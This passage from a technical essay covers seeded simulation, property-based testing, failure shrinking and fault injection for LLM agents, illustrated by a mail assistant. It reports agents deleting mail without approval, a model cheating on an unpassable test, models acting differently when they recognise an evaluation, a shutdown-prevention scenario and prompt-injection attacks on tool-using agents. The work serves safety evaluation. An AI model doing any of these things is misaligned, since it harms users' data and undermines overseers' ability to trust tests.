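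Antithesis keeps its code private, but the Bitcoin research centre Brink (2026) has built a similar hypervisor called Bedrock and explained how it handles time. Bedrock intercepts a program's requests for the time and calculates each answer from the number of instructions the program has executed. Timer signals also have to arrive at the same instruction in every run. The processor can send an alert after a given number of instructions, but in Brink's tests the alert came up to 301 instructions late. Bedrock can therefore set the alert early and execute the remaining instructions one at a time. A feature of newer Intel chips reduced the delay to at most one instruction on one type of chip Brink tested and to a few more on an older type, so Bedrock needs few single steps.

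| | What it controls | What the program must do |
|---|---|---|
| FoundationDB | Machines, network, disks, time and scheduling | Use the project's own programming language, Flow |
| TigerBeetle | Network, storage and time | Be deterministic by design |
| Antithesis | A whole virtual computer | Run in Linux containers without the internet |

A hypervisor can run checks that developers put inside the program, so TigerBeetle's claim that a hypervisor tests a system only from the outside is slightly too strong. But comparing the internal state of several replicas at the same moment is much easier when one simulator runs them all.

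A hypervisor would suit many agent harnesses, because few of their developers wrote them with simulation in mind, but the model is harder to accommodate. According to Antithesis' *Handling external dependencies*, the test environment has no internet access, so customers have to run each outside service in a container or mock it. A harness in that environment therefore can't call a hosted model. Antithesis also says the virtual computer has 10 GB of memory by default, which is too little for a large model. The evaluator would have to supply scripted or recorded replies, or run a small model.

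### Seeding an agent's surroundings

Everything in the mail assistant's world except the model can follow the database engineers' approach fairly closely.

*Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026), which deals with an older, rule-based kind of agent, requires the agent's code to get the time, delays and random numbers from the simulated environment and never from the operating system. For a language-model agent, the simulator also has to assign a duration to each model call. If every call counts as 20 simulated seconds, a login token that lasts 15 minutes will expire at the same step in every run, however busy the model's server is. Separating simulated from real time also gives slow models time to reply, which lets *τ-Voice*, a benchmark for voice agents, use a powerful model to play the caller.

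If the harness makes two tool calls at once, the simulator's scheduler picks which finishes first. A run with a different seed can test the other order.

**The tools.** The mailbox is a program with a database, and a seeded random number generator produces its errors. If all calls shared one stream of random numbers, an extra call would change the later draws, as on a model server. *CostBench* (2025), a benchmark for planning with tools, avoids this by computing a separate seed for each query and tool from one global seed. The mail simulator could similarly compute a seed for each numbered call to each tool.

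The **memory store** has to start each run with the same contents and return equally relevant notes in a fixed order. If it uses a model to search by meaning, that model has to be deterministic too.

*Gaia2* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps. It schedules messages from other people at set times or makes them depend on earlier events. Given the same starting state and seed, its environment behaves the same way in every run. If a language model plays the user, the evaluator also has to control variation in the model's replies.

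Evaluators still have to assemble most of this themselves. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that no comprehensive framework yet manages randomness across an agent's prompts, model, tools, memory and environment.

### Four ways to supply the model's replies

| Source of replies | What the seed brings back | What the runs can test |
|---|---|---|
| Script | The whole run | The harness and tools |
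| Recording | The whole run, while requests still match | How a changed harness handles the same replies |
| Local model with deterministic inference | The whole run, on the same software and hardware | What that model does in many different worlds |
| Live hosted model | The world, but not the replies | What that model does, and how often |

A *scripted* model is an ordinary program that returns replies the evaluator wrote or generated. It takes almost no compute to run, so it suits overnight testing on the scale of FoundationDB's. For example, evaluators can script a request to delete mail right after a timeout and check whether the harness blocks it under thousands of combinations of faults and delays. They would need other tests to find out whether a real model would ever make that request.

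*Recorded* replies come from a real model, but they stop fitting as soon as a new seed puts different messages in the inbox.

A *local* model with deterministic inference can react to any world the simulator creates, and the same seed still reproduces the whole run. *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (2026), which simulates historical events with model-driven characters, used greedy decoding, switched off one optimisation and reloaded the model between calls. Its runs then repeated bit for bit in each environment tested, though numerical differences between types of hardware remained. This approach is the closest equivalent to FoundationDB's simulator, but it requires an open-weight model, and a failure found with that model may not occur with the hosted model the company uses.

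Running a live model in a deterministic world lets an evaluator estimate its failure rate without noise from, for example, an unreliable mail server. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran models at temperature 1 with ten simulated tools that always give the same output for the same input, so any variation between runs had to come from the models. To reproduce a particular failure, the evaluator has to record the model's replies during the run, then replay them with the same seed.

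### One seeded run of the mail assistant

Suppose the evaluator uses a local model on a deterministic server and starts a run with seed 4187.

1. The simulator combines 4187 with the name of each part to get separate seeds for the mailbox, the mail server, the user and the model. It fills the inbox with 3,000 messages, including 200 old newsletters, and sets the clock to 9:00 on a Monday.
2. The user asks the assistant to tidy the inbox and never to delete anything without asking. The assistant saves the rule as a note.
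3. Each step takes 20 simulated seconds. At 9:10, after step 30, a scheduled message arrives from a colleague.
4. At step 40, the harness compacts the history. The model writes the summary, and with this seed it leaves out the rule.
5. At step 61, the assistant tries to archive the newsletters. The simulator calculates the outcome from 4187, the tool's name and the number of the call, and the mail server times out. A hook like BUGGIFY has raised the chance of a timeout from one in 50 to one in four.
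6. At step 62, the assistant asks to delete the newsletters. The oracle finds no approval from the user, so it stops the run and prints the seed and the step.

Running seed 4187 again reproduces the deletion. The evaluator can then turn off only the timeout to see whether the assistant would have archived the newsletters as planned. The evaluator can also keep the world unchanged and run the model with 100 different seeds. If the assistant deletes mail in 40 of those runs, this world is dangerous, but if it does so in only one, the deletion under seed 4187 was mostly due to chance in the model's sampling.

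With a hosted model, the run would soon take a different course. The assistant might archive the newsletters at step 48, or in two batches. The timeout would still happen, because it is triggered by the first archive call rather than at step 61.

The hook made timeouts more than 12 times as common, so the share of seeds that end in a deletion differs from the rate users would experience. The evaluator can correct for this by reweighting the runs, as in importance sampling, or can use the normal timeout rate and accept that most runs will be uneventful.

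### Writing the tools or having a model imitate them

In a coded world such as AppWorld, programmers write every tool and keep the data in a real database. According to *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), AppWorld took 14 months and about 60,000 lines of code for the engine alone. The τ-bench family of customer-service tests also has coded tools and a database, but a language model plays the customer, so only part of its world is repeatable.

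Having a language model imitate the tools is much quicker. ToolEmu introduced this approach to agent safety testing in 2023. A recent example is Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator*, in which the developer writes a tool's name, inputs and description but leaves its code empty. When the agent calls the tool, a model invents a plausible result. Tools that share data, such as one that books flights and one that looks up bookings, can read the same record of earlier calls. The software checks that each result has the right format, but a correctly formatted result can still be false. Strands Agents gives no error rates.

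Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured such errors directly. They gave seven models the exact state of a simulated environment, a tool call and the tool's own code, then asked for the tool's reply and the changes to the state. A real execution supplied the correct answers. The results for DeepSeek-V3.2 were:

| Changes the tool call should make | Reply exactly right | State exactly right |
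|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3 to 6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 26% | 4% |

All seven models were nearly perfect when nothing had to change and much worse when something did. Some mismatches may be unavoidable, because a tool can write the current time into its data and the model may not have access to that time. The models also answered without extended reasoning, and newer ones may do better. But the gap between the two columns is worrying for safety tests, since a task such as archiving 200 newsletters changes far more than 12 things. An agent can receive a correct confirmation while the recorded state is wrong, and the oracle may then evaluate that incorrect state.

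The test was also easier than a real simulation in one respect, because the models got the true state before every call. In a long run, a model imitating a tool has to work from its own earlier answers. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such simulators, reports that models trained for this task can predict single steps in structured text games with about 99% accuracy, but that errors build up over many steps, especially in open-ended settings such as online shops.

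Chuang and colleagues obtained a much lower error rate for a system they built at PayPal. After each tool call, a model rereads the whole conversation to work out the current state instead of building on its previous guess. Tools returned invented, unsupported information in 1.33% of conversations when GPT-5 tracked the state and in 3.61% when a weaker model did. These conversations had at most ten turns, and each scenario listed the facts that the tools would need. When the researchers removed some of those facts, the tools returned more invented information. The measure is also more lenient than an exact match. It relies on model judges that agreed with human experts in just over 90% of cases, so a figure as small as 1.33% is only approximate.

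Imperfect imitations of tools can be adequate for some tests. In *Gecko* (2026), a model judged whether agents had completed their tasks. Its true positive rate was 96.7% when the agents used real tools and 91.3% when they used imitated ones, while its true negative rate was 87.5% in both cases. An evaluator looking for obvious failures across hundreds of tools might accept the lower true positive rate. For testing a rule such as "no deletion without approval", a mailbox implemented in code is safer, because its database records exactly which messages are gone.

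Failures are also easier to repeat with coded tools than with imitated ones. The evaluator can reproduce a coded tool's results from its seed and starting state. An imitated tool calls a model every time the agent uses it, which costs money and adds another source of randomness to the run. If that model is hosted, the evaluator has to save every tool result to be able to repeat the run.

Some systems combine the two. *Firefly* (2026) looks up each call in a store of real tool results. If a call differs only slightly from a stored one, a model adapts the stored result, and if the call differs too much, the agent gets an error. In tests, 78.9% of the results that reached agents were exact copies of real ones. For the mail assistant, a developer could write the mailbox in code and use a model only to write the text of incoming messages, which would be generated once and saved with the starting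 state.

### Errors in the simulated world

The main objection to testing agents in a simulated world is that they may behave differently in the real one. One reason is that the simulator may be wrong, even if it is written in code.

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of whether business agents stay within their instructions, found four faults in its own sandbox during a pilot. A search with unfamiliar syntax returned nothing instead of an error. If the agent misspelled a field name, the sandbox ignored the filter and returned the whole database. Every portfolio reference returned the same plausible figures. A broad search returned only the 50 most compliant records, so the agent couldn't reach the records it was supposed to leave alone. This last fault completely hid the kind of failure the study was meant to measure, and it caused no test to fail. The researchers found it by deliberately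 looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent.

Evaluators can check a simulator against the real service by sending the same calls to both. *AgentOrch* (2026) recorded calls to real services and replayed them in its simulated versions, with no model running. By the benchmark's own scoring, 97.75% of the executions and 99.32% of the side effects matched. However, the calls came from reference runs, which show how to do a task properly, so they may not test how accurately the simulator handles the other calls an agent makes when it goes wrong.

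*MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from the office software Lark with 50 recorded interactions, half of which had failed. The simulated and real tools started from the same data. Tools built only from Lark's documentation returned generic error messages, while those built from observed behavior reproduced Lark's specific error codes and formats. An agent bases its next step partly on such messages. The mail assistant might wait if told "Mailbox busy, try again in 30 seconds", but might not if told only "request failed".

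A benchmark's answer key can be wrong too. Princeton's page on *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, such as incorrect answers and contradictory policies. Sierra, which developed τ-bench, has since added corrections from users to the benchmark's latest version.

People are especially hard to simulate realistically. Li and colleagues cite a comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 real participants on 165 tasks, in which many of the simulated users were too polite and forgiving. In another study they cite, agents succeeded much less often when the user was a model trained on real conversations than when it was a general assistant told to act like a user. A simulated owner of the mail account might answer every request for approval clearly and at once, while a real owner might reply "sure, whatever" to a question about one folder, which the assistant might take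 as permission for all of them.

### Models that recognise a test

Ordinary programs can detect a simulation too. Antithesis sets a variable that programs can check to see whether they are running in its simulator, and suggests that customers use it to switch to mock services. This does no harm, because a database won't behave differently during a test unless someone programs it to. But a language model that suspects a test might become more cautious without being programmed to. The mail assistant, for example, may ask for approval more often than it would in real use, which would make the measured deletion rate too low.

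Petri, a tool for finding misbehavior in models, shows how noticeable a simulation can be. An auditor model plays the user and imitates the tools, and another model judges the transcript. Anthropic developed Petri and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, it handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

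Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, asked a judge model to tell transcripts of Petri tests from transcripts of real use. The judge saw one of each at a time and mistook the test for the real transcript in only 4.6% of pairs. If the two were indistinguishable, it would do so in half. The figure rose to 32.8% when the auditor was given real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build its scenarios from.

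The evaluations gave a coding agent a bug to fix, a test that could not pass and an instruction not to change the test. Making the evaluations more realistic did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. That is mildly reassuring, but the judge could still usually identify the evaluation, and Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behavior only when it is almost certain that a situation is real. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since retired, as auditor, subject and judge.

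Realistic materials helped much less when the scenario was suspicious. When the model learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it, the judge mistook almost none of the tests for real use, even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the share to 15.0%, and adding the materials raised it to 19.3%. Realistic tools and messages should help more in a much less dramatic test, such as whether an assistant will tidy an inbox without deleting anything.

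Models also sometimes mistake real use for a test. When Kissane and colleagues gave two Claude models harmful requests from real conversations, the models said they suspected a test in about 1% of cases. The judge also rated some real coding sessions as tests. If a deployed agent mistakes an unusual situation for a test, a simulation that it also recognizes as a test may predict its behavior in that situation quite well.

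Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tried two other changes. A second model checked each of the auditor's messages and sent back any that seemed implausible to be rewritten, and researchers rewrote the scenarios by hand. Together, these changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The researchers mainly worked on cases where a model stated that it suspected a test, and they don't know how much the changes affected unstated suspicions.

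With greater realism, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and among more ordinary material, rather than behaved better. An evaluator who makes the mail test more realistic should therefore check how many runs still reach the point where a deletion is tempting, because a lower deletion rate may only mean that fewer runs got there.

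OpenAI's method of continuing real conversations avoids much of the problem of models recognizing tests, since GPT-5.2 classified the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones. But those tests start from what has already happened to users, while a seeded world can produce combinations of faults that no user has encountered yet.

A failure in simulation is evidence even if the model can recognise the simulation. If the assistant deletes mail in a seeded run, and the mailbox and its error messages match the real service, then the assistant can make that mistake. A clean record is weaker evidence, because the simulator may have left out the condition that triggers a failure, or the model may have behaved more carefully because it recognised the test. TigerBeetle's database simulator can also leave out such conditions. *A Descent Into the Vörtex* (TigerBeetle, 2025)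 describes a second set of tests that are deliberately not deterministic. An agent evaluator could also run some sessions on a real mail server with disposable accounts, recording every call so that any failure can be replayed.

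## Generating test sequences and shrinking the failures

A simulator can run the mail assistant through thousands of inboxes overnight, but someone has to decide what happens in each run and what counts as a failure. When a run fails, most of its steps are probably irrelevant to the failure. Property-based testing helps with all three problems. The tester writes a general rule, and a program generates many inputs, checks the rule on each, and shortens any failing input to one that still fails.

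### Rules instead of examples

An ordinary test gives one input and the expected output. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) describes a tool for the programming language Haskell that lets a programmer state a rule that should hold for all inputs. For example, joining two lists and reversing the result should give the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. The tool generates 100 random cases and checks the rule on each. When Claessen and Hughes deliberately wrote the rule with the reversed lists in the wrong order, the tool found a counterexample on its first try, with the lists [2] and [−2, 1].

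Many rules hold only under a *precondition*. Inserting a number into a sorted list should give a sorted list, but the rule doesn't apply to unsorted lists. QuickCheck discards inputs that don't meet the precondition and generates new ones, which can make a test much weaker than it looks. Short lists are more likely to be sorted by chance, so 81 of the 100 lists that QuickCheck kept had at most one element. In a larger program, over 95% of the accepted tests were trivial until Claessen and Hughes wrote a generator designed to produce harder cases.

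The rule "no deletion without approval" has the same weakness, because every run without a deletion satisfies it. An evaluator who reports 10,000 clean runs should also report how many included an attempt to delete something.

The original QuickCheck did not shrink its counterexamples. Claessen and Hughes credit a user, Andy Gill, with adding shrinking. After a failure, Gill's version tried smaller but similar inputs to find one that also failed.

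### Testing a system that remembers

The result of deleting a message depends on what happened before, unlike the result of reversing a list. In 2002, Claessen and Hughes extended their method, property-based testing, to programs with side effects. In the stateful form of the method, each test is a sequence of operations, and the tester also writes a *state model*, a very simple program that tracks what should be true. For each operation, the tester specifies when it is allowed, how it changes the state model, and what result the real system should give.

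To test approvals, the state model needs only a list of the folders whose messages the assistant may currently delete. It adds a folder when the user approves it and removes the folder when the user withdraws approval. The generator picks operations whose preconditions hold, runs them on both the real harness and the state model, and reports any mismatch.

### Three rules for the mail assistant

A *safety property* is a rule that something bad never happens. If a trajectory breaks the rule, some finite beginning of it already does, and nothing later can repair that. "The assistant eventually finishes tidying" is a different kind of rule. No finite log can disprove it, because the assistant could still finish later.

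This makes safety properties well suited to replay. The log up to the violation is all the evidence anyone needs, so an evaluator can save it, replay it and check it again. Here are three for the mail assistant:

- *Approval*: before each deletion, the user approved deleting that message and has not withdrawn the approval since.
- *Stop*: once the harness receives the user's order to stop, it starts no tool call that changes the mailbox until the user says to continue.
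- *Retention*: every prompt that the harness sends to the model contains every rule that the user has set and not withdrawn.

For a message *m* and a step *t*, the approval rule is:

> if deleted(m, t), then approved(m, s) for some s < t, and withdrawn(m, q) for no q with s < q < t

The rule refers to a particular message, so permission to delete one newsletter doesn't cover the whole inbox. The stop rule describes what Summer Yue wanted when the agent kept deleting mail. The retention rule catches the problem earliest. In the original example, it fails at step 41, right after the compaction, and the deletion comes at step 62. It also fails more often, since most sessions that lost the user's rule in the compaction experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues ended without a deletion.

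Researchers often write such rules in *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) uses it to check agents' tool calls. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that simple temporal logics can't express a limit on a rate because they lack arithmetic. One trajectory is enough to show that an assistant sometimes deletes mail without approval, but it takes more than one to show that this happens in more than one session in 1,000. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) argues that safety is a matter of probability for agents whose behavior varies by chance.

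### A failure that spans two sessions

Suppose the developer has added a check to the delete tool that blocks any deletion the user hasn't approved. The evaluator tests it with a scripted model so every run repeats exactly. The generator can make the user approve a deletion or withdraw approval, deliver new mail, make the server time out, have the assistant archive or delete messages, compact the history, or end the session and start another.

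After many clean runs, a sequence of 62 operations breaks the approval rule. Only four of them matter:

- Operation 9: the user approves deleting the newsletters.
- Operation 17: the user withdraws the approval.
- Operation 40: the session ends and a new one begins.
- Operation 62: the assistant deletes the newsletters.

The harness had saved the approval in persistent memory, but the withdrawal removed only the running program's copy, so the new session loaded the old approval. Finding this bug required a test that spanned more than one session.

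The evaluator doesn't yet know which four operations matter. *Delta debugging*, which Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, presented as a general method for shrinking failures, can find them:

1. Cut the sequence into two parts and test each part alone. If one fails, keep only that part and start again.
2. If neither does, test the sequence with one part left out at a time. If it still fails, drop that part for good.
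3. If no part can go, cut the sequence into twice as many parts and repeat.
4. Stop when every part is a single operation and none can go.

In the example, halves and quarters don't help, because each quarter contains one of the four operations. When the sequence is split into eight parts, the algorithm can drop four of them, which leaves 32 operations. Further rounds leave 16, then 8, then 4. The search takes roughly 100 tests. Some of the shortened sequences make no sense, such as one that includes a withdrawal when there is nothing to withdraw. Zeller and Hildebrandt call the outcome of such a test "unresolved", and the algorithm treats it as if the failure had not occurred.

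The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single operation makes the failure disappear. A shorter failing sequence might still exist. In the worst case, shrinking a sequence of *n* operations takes n² + 3n tests, or 4,030 for 62 operations, but it usually takes far fewer. In Zeller and Hildebrandt's best-known demonstration, the Mozilla browser crashed after 95 user actions, and the algorithm cut these to three in 82 tests.

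Shrinking can also replace the original failure with a different one. Zeller and Hildebrandt fed random text to a formatting program called nroff until it crashed. One input shrank to two characters when any crash counted as a failure, but only to 60 when nroff had to crash in the same place as before, so the two characters had triggered a different bug. For the mail assistant, the evaluator should count only a deletion after a withdrawn approval as the same failure, not any unapproved deletion.

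### Shrinking when the model varies

Delta debugging assumes that a sequence either fails every time or never fails. With a live model, a sequence might fail in 37% of runs, like the sessions that lost the user's rule in the compaction experiment. If the evaluator removes an irrelevant email and runs the rest once, there is a 63% chance that the run passes and the algorithm keeps the email.

The opposite error, accepting a shortened sequence that has lost something important, is worse. Suppose that 100 shortened sequences have each lost something important and now fail only 2% of the time. If each is run once, the chance that at least one fails is 87%, and the algorithm would then continue from a sequence that almost never fails.

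Repeated trials turn each shrinking decision into a statistical test. If the evaluator runs each candidate 30 times and accepts it when at least five runs fail, a candidate with a 37% failure rate is wrongly rejected only 0.4% of the time, and one with a 2% failure rate is accepted 0.03% of the time. But the search takes about 3,000 runs instead of 100. The threshold also lets the failure rate fall from 37% to perhaps 20% as the sequence gets shorter, so the evaluator should remeasure it at the end.

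*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) tested this approach on an elevator controller that makes partly random decisions. Each test was a full day of traffic with thousands of passengers. The basic method runs every candidate 30 times and compares its failures with the original ones. A second version runs each candidate once and continues if it fails in a similar way. If the candidate passes, this version runs it 30 times and returns to an earlier candidate if the failure has gone. The second version had a lower median running time in all six elevator scenarios, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

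The shortened tests also reproduced the elevator failures more often than the originals did, presumably because fewer passengers meant fewer chances for the run to go differently. The same may not be true of agents, because removing a step from an agent's run also changes the prompt, which can change the model's behavior even if the step was irrelevant to the task. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 68.8% of tasks when the prompt included its own earlier replies and on 89.6% when it didn't. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that the quality of replies often holds up when much of the history is missing, but two equally good replies can still lead to different actions.

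Compaction also complicates shrinking. If the evaluator removes 30 harmless steps, the history may never get long enough for the harness to compact it, and the deletion no longer occurs. The algorithm would then treat some of those steps as essential, when only their length mattered. The evaluator can avoid this by having the test trigger compaction directly, or by replacing removed steps with harmless text of the same length.

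Repeated trials also have to start from identical copies of the state. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes tests whose results vary by chance from tests whose results vary because earlier runs left state behind. Running more trials helps only with variation due to chance.

**Fixed model replies** remove the need for statistics, because one run per candidate is enough, as in the two-session example. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model with set replies and checks the resulting traces automatically. Fixed replies are the best way to shrink a bug in the harness, but they can't show whether a real model would ever issue the deletion request. If the replies come from a recording, they may also refer to emails that the shrinking has removed.

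The evaluator can shrink a failing test by removing only events from the environment, such as incoming emails, timeouts and user messages, and letting the model write all its own replies to what remains. Valle and colleagues did the equivalent by removing passengers and letting the controller respond. Every shortened test is then a situation that could really occur, whereas removing the agent's own steps can produce a history that no agent would have written. This method still needs repeated trials.

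Fixed replies are worth trying first because they take little compute and show whether the harness breaks the rule on its own. If it doesn't, the evaluator can shrink the environment's events with a live model. Researchers already use delta debugging on language models for simpler purposes. *DDOR* (2026), for example, uses it to find the few words in a harmless prompt that make a model refuse.

### Coded checks and model judges

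All these methods depend on the oracle that decides whether a run failed. Coded rules give the same verdict every time, but they are only as good as the log. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied five rules to recorded runs from existing safety benchmarks. Each rule requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action, such as deleting data or making a payment. The results were:

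| Recorded runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC, attacks built from a chain of tool calls | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, harmless runs | 29.3% |

Three monitoring programs gave identical verdicts on all 483 STAC attacks. Most of the false alarms came from the data. An AgentDojo run contains only one user message, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything and the rules flag every payment. In τ-bench, where agents have to ask for confirmation, users gave permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs.

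More specific rules reduced false alarms. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, flagging only payments to unfamiliar recipients cut them from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, though detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. But an attacker could defeat this rule in 94% of the runs it had flagged by planting one line of text that made the recipient look familiar. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by trusting only recipients that appeared in the results of a lookup the agent had actually made.

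A check on the mail assistant should accept approvals only from the user. In one STAC attack, the agent called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted the data. The rule counted that call as an approval, so it did not flag the attack. The check should also compare the mailbox before and after each step, because looking only for calls to the delete tool would miss a deletion made with a shell command.

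Some failures leave no clear trace in the tool calls. In the R-Judge collection, the harm is often in what the agent writes, and the five rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Even the retention rule is hard to code if the summary rewords the user's instruction. An evaluator may need a language model to judge such cases.

Such judges often disagree. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, judges from different model families picked the same faulty step in only 21 of 57 cases. The newest judges also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs. Some of those mistakes may have been real, since an agent can recover from an error, but a judge that finds fault with nearly every run can't tell failed runs from successful ones.

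Shrinking makes a judge's errors more harmful, because the algorithm keeps any candidate the judge labels a failure. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs, testing 100 harmless candidates once each will produce about five false failures, and the search will continue from the first one. An evaluator should use a coded check during the search wherever possible and have a person read the final sequence.

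### Searching for failures in language-model agents

Much recent work uses language models to write property-based tests for ordinary software, as *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) describes. Fewer researchers use property-based tests on the agents themselves.

*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes U-Fuzz, a tool for testing persistent memory and the closest match to the mail assistant's problem. U-Fuzz is a *fuzzer*, a program that makes many small changes to an input and uses the results to choose the next ones. It starts from a snapshot of an agent's memory after a long conversation, then changes either the question or the memory. For example, it might reword "Where does Emma live?" or add a record that Emma has moved from Chicago to Seattle. Before running a test, it checks that the change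 is valid and works out what the agent should now do.

Across four memory systems, U-Fuzz found 45 to 73 distinct failures in 8,000 executions, while random changes found 13 to 22. A method that only tried to reach as many stored records as possible found about 30, so making the agent retrieve each record once wasn't enough to expose all the failures U-Fuzz found.

Meng and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, and their definition of failure is broad. After an update, a test fails if the old record ranks above the new one, even if the model gives the right answer. U-Fuzz tests what an agent retrieves and answers, but not what it does with its tools.

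*ChainFuzzer* (2026) tests agents' tools for ways that an attacker's text can pass from one tool to another and reach a dangerous operation. It found 365 distinct vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 agents, and about 83% of those vulnerabilities required more than one tool.

*Metamorphic testing* is useful when nobody knows the right answer. It checks whether two outputs follow a rule, such as that rewording a question should not change the answer. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes about 560,000 such tests on three language models, with an average failure rate of 18%. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports that about 62% of the 937 failures checked by hand were genuine. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and the task.

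Those tests covered single replies. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adapts the idea to agents by comparing final states instead of text, so two wordings of "tidy my inbox" should leave the mailbox in the same state. With a live model, the evaluator also needs control runs that repeat one wording.

Methods for generating long test sequences for agents are still at an early stage. *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2025) generates valid sequences of calls from a state model, but turns them into programming tasks for a language model. *ToFu* (2026), a fuzzer for agents' tools, tests one tool at a time and leaves sequences of calls to future work. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) generates conversations of up to about 38 sessions and uses a program to check that each important fact appears in the right session.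 But every conversation ends with a question, so an agent that correctly remembers that the user withdrew approval to delete mail could pass and still delete it.

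## Injecting faults into tools, messages and memory

The mail assistant deletes the newsletters right after the mail server times out, and the server times out on only one call in 50. Fault injection lets an evaluator cause that timeout on purpose. Agents tend to cope well with faults that produce an error message but much worse with faults that don't.

### From failing servers to failing tools

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces fault injection to engineers who imitated hardware faults in processors and memory. Netflix later applied it to a live service with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random to check that the system replaces them. Engineers call this kind of testing *chaos engineering*.

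Error-handling code rarely runs, so its bugs can go unnoticed for years. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) attributes up to 92% of critical failures to bad error handling. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2014) argues that simple tests of this code would have caught most such failures.

Injecting faults at random wastes many runs on parts of a system that don't affect the outcome. *Lineage-driven fault injection* starts from a good outcome, works back through the messages and data it depended on, and removes those whose loss is most likely to prevent it. For the mail assistant, a good outcome depends on the user's rule being in the prompt, so an evaluator would remove the rule from the summary before simulating a slow server.

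### Which faults an agent can see

Iannillo (2025) sorted tool faults into four kinds: the tool refuses the request, answers late, never answers, or returns something plausible but wrong. Agents have other parts that can fail in similar ways:

| Place | Crash or delay | Duplicate or out of date | Plausible but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reply | The service returns an error | The harness receives one reply twice | The reply stops halfway |
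| Tool result | The mail server times out | A search returns yesterday's inbox | The server reports success but archives nothing |
| Message between agents | A request never arrives | An old plan arrives again | A report arrives without some of its evidence |
| Persistent memory | The memory folder won't open | An old preference replaces the new one | A note belongs to another user |
| Compaction summary | The summary call fails | The summary keeps a withdrawn approval | The summary omits the user's rule |

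The agent can usually see faults in the first column, unless the harness silently retries the call. It can detect the other faults only by checking against another source. A compaction summary is especially hard to check. *Slipstream* (2026) gives examples of summaries that drop or invent facts, and points out that the agent's own behavior can't serve as an independent check because every later step depends on the summary.

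*AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on twelve kinds of tool fault, with ten tests of each. On average, the agents passed at least 8.6 of the ten tests for each execution fault, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for each data-quality fault. A test suite of mostly obvious errors can therefore make an agent look more robust than it is. In the fault mix in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 90% of the faults are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network failures.

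### Tools that stop working

In one experiment, *ReliabilityBench* made 15% to 20% of tool calls fail. The agents ran on two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and had 20 short tasks such as booking a meeting or a flight. Part of the experiment tested each type of fault on its own, with 80 runs per type. Agents completed 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with incomplete results and 93.75% with rate limits (refusals because of too many requests). The paper concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but the best and worst results differ by only four runs, which could easily be chance.

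A fixed failure rate per call causes more faults in a long task than in a short one. If 17.5% of calls fail, a task with five calls has a 62% chance of at least one fault, while a run with 62 calls would have about 11 faults on average. To study a single late timeout, an evaluator should inject it at a chosen call rather than set a failure rate.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) bases its faults on problems that developers reported. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools. A server lists what a tool can do, and agents send it structured requests and get back results or errors. The researchers had a model classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source MCP projects, then built an injector that sits between agent and server and reproduces the reported mix of faults. About 71% of the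 faults were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or missing replies.

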